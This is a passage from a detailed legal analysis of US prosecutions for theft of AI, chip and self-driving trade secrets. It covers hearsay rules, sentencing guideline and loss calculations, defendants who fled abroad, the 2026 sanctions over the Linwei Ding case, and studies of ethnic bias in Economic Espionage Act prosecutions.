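Much of the preparation for trial concerned what the four had said to one another. In *United States v. Chen* (2021), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California addressed the prosecutors' list of statements by alleged co-conspirators. A jury normally can't treat a statement made outside court as proof that what it says is true, but the federal rules of evidence let prosecutors use one conspirator's words against another if the speaker said them during the conspiracy and to further it.

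To use the co-conspirator exception to the hearsay rule, prosecutors must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, a conspiracy existed and both the person who made the statement and the defendant belonged to it. That is a much lower standard than the jury must apply to convict. A message from one engineer about the new company's plans could become evidence against three colleagues who never wrote anything incriminating. The jury would still have to decide whether the four had agreed to steal trade secrets or had only agreed to leave and compete, which is legal.

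The cases described here include five trials by a judge alone, too few to show whether defendants do better before a judge or a jury. Three of Toren's twelve defendants gave up their right to a jury, perhaps because they feared bias against people of Chinese descent. Judges acquitted Shiah, convicted Jin on only some counts, and convicted Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer. More recently, judges convicted Hao Zhang and acquitted Fujian Jinhua. Two of the five trials thus ended in full acquittal, a higher rate than in the jury trials described here.

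## How long the sentences were, and why

Most of the engineers convicted in the United States of taking AI, chip or self-driving secrets received sentences of 18 months or less. The table also includes some longer sentences from other industries for comparison.

| Defendant | Secrets | Conviction | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple's self-driving circuit board | Guilty plea | 120 days |
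| Haoyang Yu | Analog Devices' chip prototype | Jury | 6 months |
| Peter Kim | Broadcom's networking chips | Guilty plea | 8 months |
| Guy Galanti | Chip-testing design | Guilty plea | Time served, a little over 9 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI chips and supercomputers | Jury | 1 year minus a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | Guilty plea | 18 months; pardoned before serving any of it |
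| Xiaoqing Zheng | General Electric's turbines | Jury (espionage conspiracy) | 2 years |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection sensors | Guilty plea | 46 months |
| Hanjuan Jin | Motorola's telecoms technology | Judge | 4 years |
| Walter Liew | DuPont's white pigment process | Jury (including espionage) | 15 years |

### How a judge arrives at a sentence

A federal judge starts with the Sentencing Guidelines. A probation officer calculates a number called the offence level, the two sides dispute it, and the judge decides what it should be. The level and the defendant's criminal record give a recommended range in months.

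Trade secret theft starts at level 6. The judge then adds levels for financial losses above $6,500, up to 30 levels for losses above $550 million. The judge adds two more if the defendant knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States, or four if the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. If the total after the four-level increase is still below 14, the judge raises it to 14. Prosecutors can also ask for two levels for abuse of a position of trust and two for sophisticated methods.

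A guilty plea usually lowers the offense level by two, or by three if it was at least 16. Most first-time offenders get another two levels off. When a defendant is convicted on several counts, the judge adds up the losses from all the thefts and calculates one level, so Ding's seven counts did not mean seven consecutive sentences.

The range has been advisory since a Supreme Court ruling in 2005. The judge must calculate it correctly but can then sentence above or below it for reasons such as the defendant's history, the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others.

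### The same theft with two different losses

Both columns describe a hypothetical engineer with no criminal record who copies a chip design, intends to take it to a private company abroad, and pleads guilty. The columns differ only in the loss the judge finds. The example uses the Guidelines in force until 31 October 2026, which applied when Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding.

| Step | Loss of $8 million | Loss of $6,500 or less |
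|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6 | 6 |
| Financial loss | +18 | 0 |
| Secret meant to go abroad | +2 | +2 |
| Guilty plea | −3 | −2 |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 21 | 4 |
| Recommended range | 37 to 46 months | 0 to 6 months |

The engineer did the same thing in both columns, but the first range starts at just over three years and the second permits a sentence without prison. If the engineer had gone to trial and lost, the first range would rise to 51 to 63 months and the second would not change. An engineer who expects the judge to find no loss therefore gives up very little under the Guidelines by going to trial.

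A foreign government's involvement affects the sentencing range less than the loss does. If the engineer had meant to benefit a foreign government, the ranges would be 46 to 57 months and 6 to 12 months.

Neither column is an extreme case. Of the people sentenced under this guideline in fiscal year 2024, mostly for fraud and ordinary theft, 545 had loss amounts of $6,500 or less and 544 had loss amounts above $3.5 million, according to figures in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines* (2026). Each group was about a ninth of the total.

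The U.S. Sentencing Commission raised the dollar thresholds for inflation on 1 November 2026, two months after Ding was sentenced. Its *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026) estimated that the proposed adjustment would lower the offence level by two for 37 per cent of those sentenced in 2024. It would not help the engineer with the $8 million loss, because the $3.5 million threshold would have had to more than double to exceed that loss. ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News* (2026) pointed out that defence lawyers could ask to postpone a sentencing until after the change.

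Loss still matters more than anything else in the sentencing calculation after the 2026 amendments. The US Sentencing Commission considered restructuring the loss table and dropping the increase for sophisticated methods, but adopted neither proposal, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. Baker Donelson's *US Sentencing Commission Approves Sweeping Guideline Amendments* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the change when it describes the amendments as a deliberate move away from "rigid, loss-driven sentencing models".

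### Why loss is so hard to settle

When an engineer copies a chip design, the owner still has the design and can go on selling chips, so the loss is harder to value than that of a stolen car. There are at least four ways to estimate it, and the results can differ by millions of dollars.

Development cost is the easiest measure of loss to document, because a company keeps records of salaries and equipment. The Guidelines allow judges to use it for trade secrets. But it can greatly overstate the harm, since a company that spent $50 million on a design hasn't lost $50 million if the FBI has the only stolen copy.

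Market value would be a better measure, but companies rarely sell their most important secrets, so an expert usually has to estimate what a buyer would have paid for a licence.

The thief's gain is sometimes easier to find than the victim's loss, for example in an employment contract, and Liming Li's plea agreement counted his later pay as part of the loss. The Guidelines let a judge use the gain instead only when there was a loss that nobody can reasonably calculate, so a judge can't use it when there was no loss.

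Actual loss is the fairest measure of the harm to the owner, but it is often close to zero when agents recover the files before anyone uses them. Prosecutors can then rely on intended loss, because the Guidelines use the greater of the actual loss and the loss the defendant meant to cause. Intended loss includes harm that was unlikely or even impossible, so it applies even if the thief is caught early.

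Intended loss is hard to prove because it covers only the financial harm that the defendant purposely set out to cause. A jury can convict someone of theft for knowing that the owner would be injured. An engineer who wants to found a rich company may know that a competitor will suffer without that being the goal, so a theft conviction doesn't prove intended loss.

A judge sentenced Xiaorong You, the chemist who took formulas for drink-can coatings, to 14 years. The formulas had cost their owners nearly $120 million to develop. The appeals court upheld her conviction but threw out the sentence because of mistakes in calculating the intended loss.

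### What the secrets in court were worth

*What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, by Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat, is the main study of these valuations. It uses figures from more than a decade of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. Typical values were around $5 million, and the highest reached $250 million. The values followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most secrets were worth fairly modest sums and a few were worth far more, so the average is a poor guide to the value in any one case.

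Reid and colleagues compared three kinds of methods for valuing a secret. Income methods estimate the secret's future earnings, cost methods add up the cost of developing it, and market methods use the price of something similar. The results did not differ notably between methods.

The choice of method may still matter. The comparison is between groups of cases, and two methods can give similar figures overall but very different ones for a single chip design. Prosecutors may also have chosen whichever method worked best for each secret, which would hide the differences between methods.

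The study found a difference between the secrets' estimated worth and the values used at sentencing. Its conclusion that the Act "has not been used to its full capacity" suggests that the sentencing values were generally too low. Plea bargaining could explain much of the difference, since the two sides can agree on a figure that leaves out the secret's value, as they did in Liming Li's case. Judges may also have been right to use lower values, because the value of a secret differs from the loss caused by copying it.

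### Ding's sentence

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, which is court-ordered repayment to the victim. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued for a sentencing range of zero to six months, saying that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding meant to cause any.

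At trial, prosecutors called a computer science professor from MIT to help show that Google's technology was extremely valuable, Law360 reported. But even if the professor was right, that value was only an upper limit on the harm, and Google still had the technology.

Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, during which he must follow court-ordered conditions. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller reported. The prison term was about twice the top of the range Ding's lawyers had proposed, but far below the 51 to 63 months that an $8 million loss would have produced for a first-time offender convicted at trial of taking secrets abroad.

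Chhabria's rulings before the sentencing give some idea of why he chose a short term. He had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of launching his start-up. Incompetence doesn't directly reduce intended loss, since even impossible harm counts, but it makes a serious plan to take business from Google harder to believe. But Chhabria also thought the evidence that Ding stole for his own benefit was overwhelming, which may explain why he rejected home confinement.

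Chhabria probably set the term one day short of a year because of immigration law. Ding is a Chinese citizen, and a theft conviction with a term of at least a year can make deportation almost automatic. Judges often choose a year and a day instead, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only on terms longer than a year. Ding could therefore serve about seven weeks more than he would have with a year and a day.

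Reports of Ding's fine differ. Miller gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. One of them probably added or dropped a zero. The smaller figure is more likely to be right, because Miller had covered the case for months and Business Today relied partly on another news agency's report. Only the written judgment can settle the question.

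### Zhang and Kim

Judge Edward Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered $146,984 in restitution, an amount both sides had agreed on. Davila imposed no fine and recommended a minimum-security camp near Zhang's family in San Jose.

Davila lowered the term in two steps, according to the minutes of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He took off two offense levels for Zhang's help to the government, then granted a variance, which is a sentence outside the recommended range. Since he needed a variance to reach 120 days, the range must have started at about four months or more even after the credit for helping. Based on the sentencing table, it probably started at eight months or more before that credit. Zhang's term is therefore a poor guide to the sentence an engineer who refuses to cooperate could expect for taking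 a similar document.

Kim had worked at Broadcom for about two decades and joined a Chinese chip start-up soon after leaving. He got eight months, twice Zhang's term. Both men took hardware-related files and pleaded guilty, so Zhang's cooperation may explain much of the difference.

### Levandowski and the pardon

Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison for Levandowski, and his lawyers asked for a year of home confinement. Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020) reported that prosecutors wanted prison as a deterrent and called his conduct "brazen and shocking". Judge William Alsup agreed that he had to go to prison and sentenced him to 18 months. Alsup said it was the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, and that home confinement would encourage other brilliant engineers to steal.

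Alsup also ordered a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. He let Levandowski stay out of prison until the danger from the COVID-19 pandemic had eased.

Levandowski never went to prison, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, on Trump's last night in office. The White House said that Levandowski had "paid a significant price" and planned to use his talents for the public good, and it listed supporters including the investor Peter Thiel. A pardon forgives the punishment without finding the person innocent, so it doesn't change what Levandowski admitted. Because of the pardon, Levandowski, who admitted taking 14,000 files, spent less time in prison than Zhang, whose conviction concerned 25 pages.

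### The longer terms

Gong copied 3,600 files on missile-detection sensors, more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job at one of his employer's main competitors. Judge John Walter sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California (*Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

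Prosecutors said the secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If Walter had set the loss at even $200 million, the sentencing guideline range for a first-time offender who pleaded guilty would have started at 70 months. He must have used a much smaller loss or sentenced well below the range.

The military use of the technology and Gong's past probably weighed heavily against him. He had applied several times to Chinese government talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022, while working for other American companies. At sentencing, prosecutors argued that the theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. Gong had pleaded guilty only to theft, so they did not have to prove economic espionage to a jury.

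Liew's 15-year sentence is easier to explain. According to Sidley, he allegedly had contracts to supply DuPont's process, so it was clear what he meant to do with the secrets. The jury also convicted him of tax and bankruptcy offences. Ding, by contrast, had no paying customer for Google's documents.

### Whether the terms are too light

The case for longer sentences starts with the money involved. A secret that cost tens of millions of dollars to develop can give a start-up a large advantage, and a founder might reasonably risk a year in prison to get it. Ding received about one-seventieth of the maximum for his theft convictions. The restitution orders are also small, because they don't cover the secret's value. Some South Korean engineers have received much longer terms for taking chip technology.

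Comparing Ding's term with the maximum is not very informative, because the maximum also has to cover people who, like Liew, sell a whole industrial process. Restitution is meant to repay the victim's losses and some of its costs, so a small order can mean that the company got its files back before anyone used them. A better argument for a severe sentence is that early detection was luck. Ding kept Google's documents for more than a year and might have used them if an informant hadn't contacted the company.

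Defence lawyers reply that prison is only part of the punishment. Daniel Olmos, who represented both Zhang and Liming Li, asked that Li serve no more than the 16 days he had already spent in custody. Olmos and Wu stressed that years of investigation had found no evidence that Li gave his employer's files to anyone, and that much of the code was more than ten years old. Agents had described him as "truthful and cooperative" after he answered questions for about seven hours without a lawyer.

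Sixteen days was an ambitious request, since the method used in the example gives a range of 8 to 14 months on the agreed loss of $206,582, even without an increase for sending secrets abroad. But the lawyers made a good point about use. Someone who keeps old code to study at home has done much less harm than someone who builds a competing product with it, and the law should allow for that difference.

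The uneven sentences for similar conduct are harder to defend. Jin's case was much like Ding's, including the split between theft and espionage, and there was no proof that she had passed the documents on. But she got four years and he got less than one. Zheng, whose espionage conviction stood, got two. Raising every sentence would not fix this, because so much depends on how a judge values a secret that nobody has sold and, often, nobody has used.

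## Defendants beyond the reach of US courts

Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer accused of taking the source code for its self-driving project, faces up to 60 years in prison on six theft counts, but he flew to China in 2018 and no arrest has been publicly reported since. His absence is not unusual. The lawyer Andrew Kim counted 17 absent defendants in a study of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions.

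The Act can apply to thefts committed abroad if the offender is a US national or if someone took a step towards the crime inside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wang allegedly stole the files while working in California, so the Act covers him, but federal rules don't allow a trial to begin without the defendant. A company can appear through its lawyers, although Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons.

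### Wang's flight

FBI agents searched Wang's home in Mountain View on 27 June 2018 and seized several of his devices. Wang told them he had no plans to travel. At about 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Guangzhou, and he flew out at about 11:55, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023).

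Wang may have lied to the agents, or he may have decided to travel only after they searched his home. Prosecutors did not charge him with making a false statement.

The agents may not have had enough evidence to hold him that evening. Apple's access logs were weak evidence on their own, because he had been entitled to open the files. The best evidence was on the devices, which the agents had just seized and would have had little time to examine.

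A grand jury indicted Wang on 11 April 2023, and the court issued an arrest warrant with no bail. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, and the earliest of the alleged April 2018 thefts took place on about the 14th, so they had about three days left. The first count, over code he allegedly took in August 2016, appears to have been brought too late. Prosecutors could argue that the five-year period stopped running when he fled, or that he still possessed the stolen code when agents searched his home, but no judge will need to decide this unless he returns.

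### Arresting early or waiting

Agents need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A search warrant also requires probable cause, but only to believe that the place contains evidence of a crime. Agents can therefore have enough evidence to search a home but not to arrest the person who lives there.

The search then warns the suspect, who may leave while examiners are still looking for the files. Arresting too early can put an innocent person in jail and end a career. It also puts pressure on prosecutors, who normally have 30 days after an arrest to get an indictment and then 70 days to begin the trial. Judges can exclude many kinds of delay from the second limit, so Jizhong Chen's case could stay open for almost eight years.

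Agents searched Xiaolang Zhang's home on the same day as Wang's, but they had much better evidence against Zhang because he admitted copying Apple's data. Ten days later, they learned he had bought a last-minute ticket to China, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he passed through security. Losing Wang may have made them more alert, but Zhang's admissions probably mattered more.

Apple had already found photographs and company files on Chen's devices when agents arrested him in January 2019. He was due to fly to China the next day, and Apple had suspended him less than two weeks earlier.

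The FBI searched Linwei Ding's home the day before his flight to Beijing but didn't arrest him until March 2024, after a grand jury had indicted him. He was still in California. Wang's case began with a similar search, and agents had no reliable way of knowing which man would leave.

Investigators can sometimes avoid alerting a suspect by getting a warrant for the suspect's cloud account and a court order that stops the provider from revealing the warrant. That could work against someone who, like Ding, stored the files online, but it would not have uncovered the copies on Wang's desktop computer and external drive.

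### Sealed charges and arrests in third countries

The United States has no extradition treaty with China. Chinese law also forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, so a treaty alone would probably change little. Prosecutors usually have to wait for the suspect to leave China.

A sealed indictment makes that wait more useful. After a grand jury approves the charges, a judge keeps them secret so that the suspect doesn't know which countries to avoid. If the suspect enters a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States, American officials can ask its police to make an arrest and then send a formal extradition request. A local court usually checks whether the alleged conduct is a crime in both countries.

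US prosecutors brought Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, to trial by having him arrested abroad. Xu, who was not an insider himself, cultivated employees of aviation companies, including an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. The engineer began cooperating with the FBI and arranged to meet Xu in Belgium, where police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018 on a US complaint that was still secret. Belgium extradited Xu that October. A jury in Ohio convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

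Xu served about a third of that sentence before the United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China in November 2024, six years and eight months after his arrest. A jury still heard the evidence against him and convicted him, which has never happened in Wang's case.

Xu's case is hard to repeat because he had a reason to travel. His job was to obtain information, and the FBI had a cooperating engineer who could offer it to him. An engineer who already has the files and a job in China can stay there. Some countries also refuse to extradite someone American agents tricked into entering the country.

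Arresting a defendant for the United States can have serious consequences for the country that does it. In December 2018, Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, on fraud charges at the request of the United States. Days later, China detained two Canadians. Meng fought extradition for almost three years, and Canada never handed her over. She returned to China in September 2021 after making a deal with American prosecutors.

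Prosecutors kept Wang's indictment sealed for only five weeks. Secrecy was less useful than usual because he already knew from the search that he was under investigation. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in May 2023. Publicity seems to have been part of the purpose, since the US attorney linked the charges to a new federal task force on sensitive technology.

### What charges achieve without an arrest

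An indictment stops the five-year statute of limitations from running, so prosecutors can still try Wang if he comes back in ten years. It also makes travel risky for him and gives other employers a reason to ask what he brought with him. These effects can be a real penalty for an engineer who wants an international career.

It does much less for Apple. A court can't order Wang to pay restitution without convicting him. In the indictment, prosecutors also seek forfeiture of any proceeds, or of other property if the proceeds are gone, but this too requires a conviction. And an indictment can't retrieve any copies he may have taken to China.

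Wang is presumed innocent, but he can't clear his name without returning to face arrest, and American courts often refuse to hear challenges from defendants who stay away. As the case ages, witnesses forget and change jobs, though logs and copied files last well if someone preserves them. A trial would now concern secrets from a car project that Apple abandoned in 2024 without ever selling a car.

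### The October 2026 sanctions

Governments can also act against companies abroad without a trial. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese memory-chip maker, days before prosecutors announced its indictment. The company lost access to American chip-making equipment long before a judge acquitted it in 2024.

Congress created a more specific tool with the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which became law on 5 January 2023. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes it as a response to cases where the thieves, or those who benefit from the theft, are beyond the reach of US courts.

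A US law, *50 USC 1709*, requires the president to report at least once a year on foreign people and companies involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. It covers only thefts on or after 5 January 2023, so Wang's alleged thefts are too old to qualify. The theft must also pose, or have contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed measures on each company named, unless he grants a waiver in the national interest. Foreign individuals face frozen assets and a visa ban. The law expires in January 2030.

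The first use, in February 2026, also concerned an insider. Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, had stolen eight "zero-day exploits", ways to attack software through flaws that have no fix, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The sanctions targeted the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

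On 19 October 2026 the State Department used the law against five Chinese entities connected to Ding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives three different grounds:

- Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft.
- MiraclePlus, the Beijing incubator and investment firm, had provided significant support for it.
- Two MiraclePlus funds and a company wholly owned by one of them were under common ownership or control with MiraclePlus.

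The Treasury's entries for the funds and their subsidiary, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), list five measures, the legal minimum. The first freezes property under American jurisdiction and bans all transactions with the entity except imports of goods. It is so broad that little is added by the other four, which restrict large loans from American banks, foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers, and significant American investment in the entity's shares or debt.

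American companies can do almost no business with the sanctioned entities, just as with those under full blocking sanctions. Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a Chinese opinion article, therefore understates the measures when it says they fall far short of full blocking sanctions because the entities are on a separate list. But the article is right that the measures have limits inside China, where MiraclePlus can still legally invest yuan in Chinese companies. The sanctions also don't name its dollar funds, although American investors and banks may avoid those too.

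The Treasury allowed until 19 January 2027 for existing dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates to end, but gave no such period for Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures". Chinese law forbids organisations from carrying out foreign sanctions that China considers discriminatory, so a bank with business in the US and China could have trouble obeying both countries' rules.

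### A convicted founder and a sanctioned investor

| | Ding | Zhisuan | MiraclePlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Stole trade secrets | Engaged in or benefited from the theft | Gave significant support |
| Decided by | Jury | State Department | State Department |
| Knowledge required | Knowing theft, and intent or knowledge that Google would be injured | Knew or should have known | None stated in the law |
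| Chance to respond before the decision | Full trial | None required by the law | None required by the law |
| Consequence | Prison and restitution | Sanctions | Sanctions |

Ding is not among the five, probably because the law applies only to foreign persons and counts anyone in the United States as a US person. If he were deported after his sentence, the government could consider listing him.

The Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on the espionage counts, according to ABC News, and a successful appeal could reinstate those seven verdicts. The sanctions don't depend on the verdicts, since theft alone is enough to impose them.

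The dates complicate the State Department's case. Ding had uploaded more than half of the documents at issue before the law took effect, and the Chinese company register dates Zhisuan to October 2023, months after the charged uploads. It is easier to argue that Zhisuan benefited, because Ding promoted the company by saying it could replicate Google's infrastructure, though he never built a product from the documents.

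The case against MiraclePlus is weaker still. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital for a stake in the company. Huxiu reported that MiraclePlus says it never invested, and that the register lists Ding as the only shareholder. Yet the court file contains an agreement dated 20 November 2023 under which a MiraclePlus fund would pay 5.026 million yuan, about $700,000, for 7 per cent of Zhisuan. The agreement and the denial could both be genuine if the parties signed the deal but never completed it. In that case, MiraclePlus's known support would be mainly a place in its programme and a chance to present to investors.

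Even a completed investment would have come seven months after the last charged upload. If the theft ended with the uploads, as Judge Vince Chhabria thought, the money could not have helped Ding commit it. The State Department could argue that support for theft includes helping the thief profit from it later. That is a reasonable policy, because investors can make stolen technology much more valuable, but it stretches the words "support for such theft". Operation Zero was a more natural target because it allegedly bought the stolen tools themselves.

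MiraclePlus may also have had little reason to suspect anything. Ding told the firm about his experience with Google's internal systems, but many former Google engineers could make a similar pitch. MiraclePlus has invested in more than 500 startups on largely standard terms. A closer check might have revealed that Ding still worked at Google, but founders are often reluctant to show early investors exactly how their technology works.

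The law's text doesn't require a court finding of theft before the government imposes sanctions, a question Law360's *US Intellectual Property Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* raised before the law was first used. In both uses so far, a court had already convicted the insider, which gives the government good evidence of the theft but little evidence about an investor who was not a party to the case. MiraclePlus can ask the government to remove it from the sanctions list or sue in an American court, where judges usually defer to the executive on sanctions. A ruling is unlikely before January, when the period for ending existing dealings runs out.

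## Collapsed China cases and the charge of profiling

Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding in March 2024, two years after the Justice Department closed the China Initiative. The department started that programme in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage on China's behalf. Several of its best-known cases collapsed, and critics accused the department of choosing suspects because of their ancestry. Ding later made a similar complaint about jury selection in his case.

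### From trade secrets to grant forms

On the Initiative's first day, prosecutors announced an indictment over Micron's memory chips, a case that fitted the Initiative's purpose. But they soon began charging university scientists who had left jobs and funding in China off forms. Federal agencies ask grant applicants to list their other posts and funding so that the agencies can tell whether applicants have time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for the same work. A scientist who left out a Chinese professorship could be charged with making a false statement or with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property.

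The Justice Department argued that hiding such ties helped the Chinese government exploit American research even when nobody stole anything, according to *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021). Courthouse News reported that Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the Initiative's steering committee, said working with foreign researchers was legal but "it is illegal to lie about it".

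Lelling was broadly right about the law, but grant forms are an unlikely place to find stolen technology, because university scientists publish most of their findings. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found that only 3 per cent of cases under the Act involved alleged theft from academic or government research institutions.

*MIT Technology Review* counted about 20 academics in the United States indicted in the programme's first three years. Only one was formally accused of stealing secrets, and four had pleaded guilty or been convicted, according to The Wire China. Many of the cases were still open, so these figures don't give a conviction rate.

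Prosecutors won some of these cases. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme and failing to report income from it. But the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) had counted seven failed prosecutions of researchers by that September. In five of these, prosecutors had accused Chinese researchers of hiding military ties on visa applications, then dropped the charges over two days in July. Documents later showed that some people in the FBI had doubted those five cases, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*.

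### Hu, Gang Chen and Tao

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the Initiative. Congress bars NASA from spending money on collaboration "with China or any Chinese-owned company". Prosecutors accused Hu of hiding a part-time job at the Beijing University of Technology to get NASA funding. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on all six counts.

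The case failed mainly because prosecutors did not prove intent. Varlan doubted that Hu knew the NASA rule covered universities. Hu had told his NASA contacts about his Chinese collaborators, but those contacts and university officials deleted the references from his application. The university's disclosure form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what staff should report. Hu's contract paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year, or a minimum of about $9,400. Varlan also found no evidence that Hu had used Chinese money, equipment or facilities for his NASA research, according to Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021).

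Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, never went to trial. Agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese connections off a 2017 grant application to the Department of Energy. A false statement is a crime only if it is material, meaning it could influence the decision at issue. *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (Thomas, 2022) reports that the department eventually told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to disclose those connections and that they would not have affected his funding.

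Prosecutors dropped the case a year after the arrest. US Attorney Rachael Rollins said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof (Department of Justice, 2022). It is hard to see why prosecutors did not settle such a basic question before arresting him.

Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lost at trial but later won his case. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), the case began when a visiting scholar, angry about an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations. The FBI found no espionage, but it learned that Tao might have accepted a second full-time professorship, at Fuzhou University in China, without telling Kansas.

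Prosecutors brought ten charges and dropped two before the trial in March 2022. The jury convicted Tao on four counts and acquitted him on the other four. The trial judge then threw out three of the convictions, all for wire fraud, because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to take anyone's money or property. The remaining conviction was for a false statement on a form about outside commitments that Tao had given his university in September 2018.

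In July 2024 the appeals court overturned that conviction too. Both federal agencies had approved Tao's grants before he filled in the form, and the university never applied for another, so there was no funding decision for his answer to influence. One judge dissented, arguing it was enough that agencies would want to know such things when they award grants.

Tao was not open with his university. He asked one colleague about splitting his time with a foreign university but said it was in Germany. He admitted to another that saying nothing would be "problematic" if anyone looked into it. The appeals court assumed that his statement was false and reversed his conviction only because the statement was not material. The university might well have been justified in disciplining him, but prosecutors had not proved a federal crime.

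Wire fraud charges like those against Hu and Tao might be more likely to succeed today. Varlan rejected the charges against Hu partly because NASA got the research it paid for. The Supreme Court has since ruled that wire fraud does not require an economic loss, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Economic Loss Requirement for Wire Fraud but Underscores Materiality* (2025). Prosecutors would still have to prove that the lie was material and that the scientist meant to deceive.

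None of the three scientists was charged with stealing a trade secret, so their cases are a poor guide to whether Ding or Xiaolang Zhang deserved prosecution. Google and Apple had records of copying before the FBI searched either man's home. The FBI suspected Hu and Tao of espionage, found none, and went on to investigate their paperwork. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reported that agents had watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States.

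Kim's earlier article, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), discusses the usual defence of such prosecutions, which compares them to jailing Al Capone for tax evasion. But prosecutors had good reason to believe Capone was also a murderer. If the FBI wrongly suspects a scientist of spying, a conviction over a form mostly punishes the scientist for having been a suspect.

### Two studies of bias

Two studies have looked for bias in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. Hu, Gang Chen and Tao do not appear in either, because prosecutors charged them under other laws.

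Kim worked with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation. Court records don't usually give a defendant's race, so the researchers sorted 276 defendants by name: 137 Western, 104 Chinese, 25 other Asian, and ten Arabic or unclear. In the finished cases, 26 per cent of defendants with Asian names were either not convicted or guilty only of lying to investigators or a similar minor offence, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names.

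*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a larger study that used an outcome test. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against each group should fail about equally often. A higher failure rate in cases against defendants with Chinese names would suggest that prosecutors had charged them on weaker evidence.

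| | Kim | Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to 2020 | 1996 to 2021 |
| Sample | 276 people in 190 cases | 384 people and 35 companies in 253 cases |
| Failed cases | 26% for Asian names, 11% for Western names; includes convictions only for minor offences | Dismissal or acquittal 13.2% more likely for Chinese names than for others |
| Sentences | Average of 23 months for Asian names, 12 for Western names | Prison terms 12.4 months longer for Chinese names than for Western names |

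The larger study also found that Chinese-named defendants faced 2.6 more counts on average but were found guilty on fewer. US citizenship gave Chinese Americans no measurable advantage over Chinese nationals in how prosecutors applied the Act.

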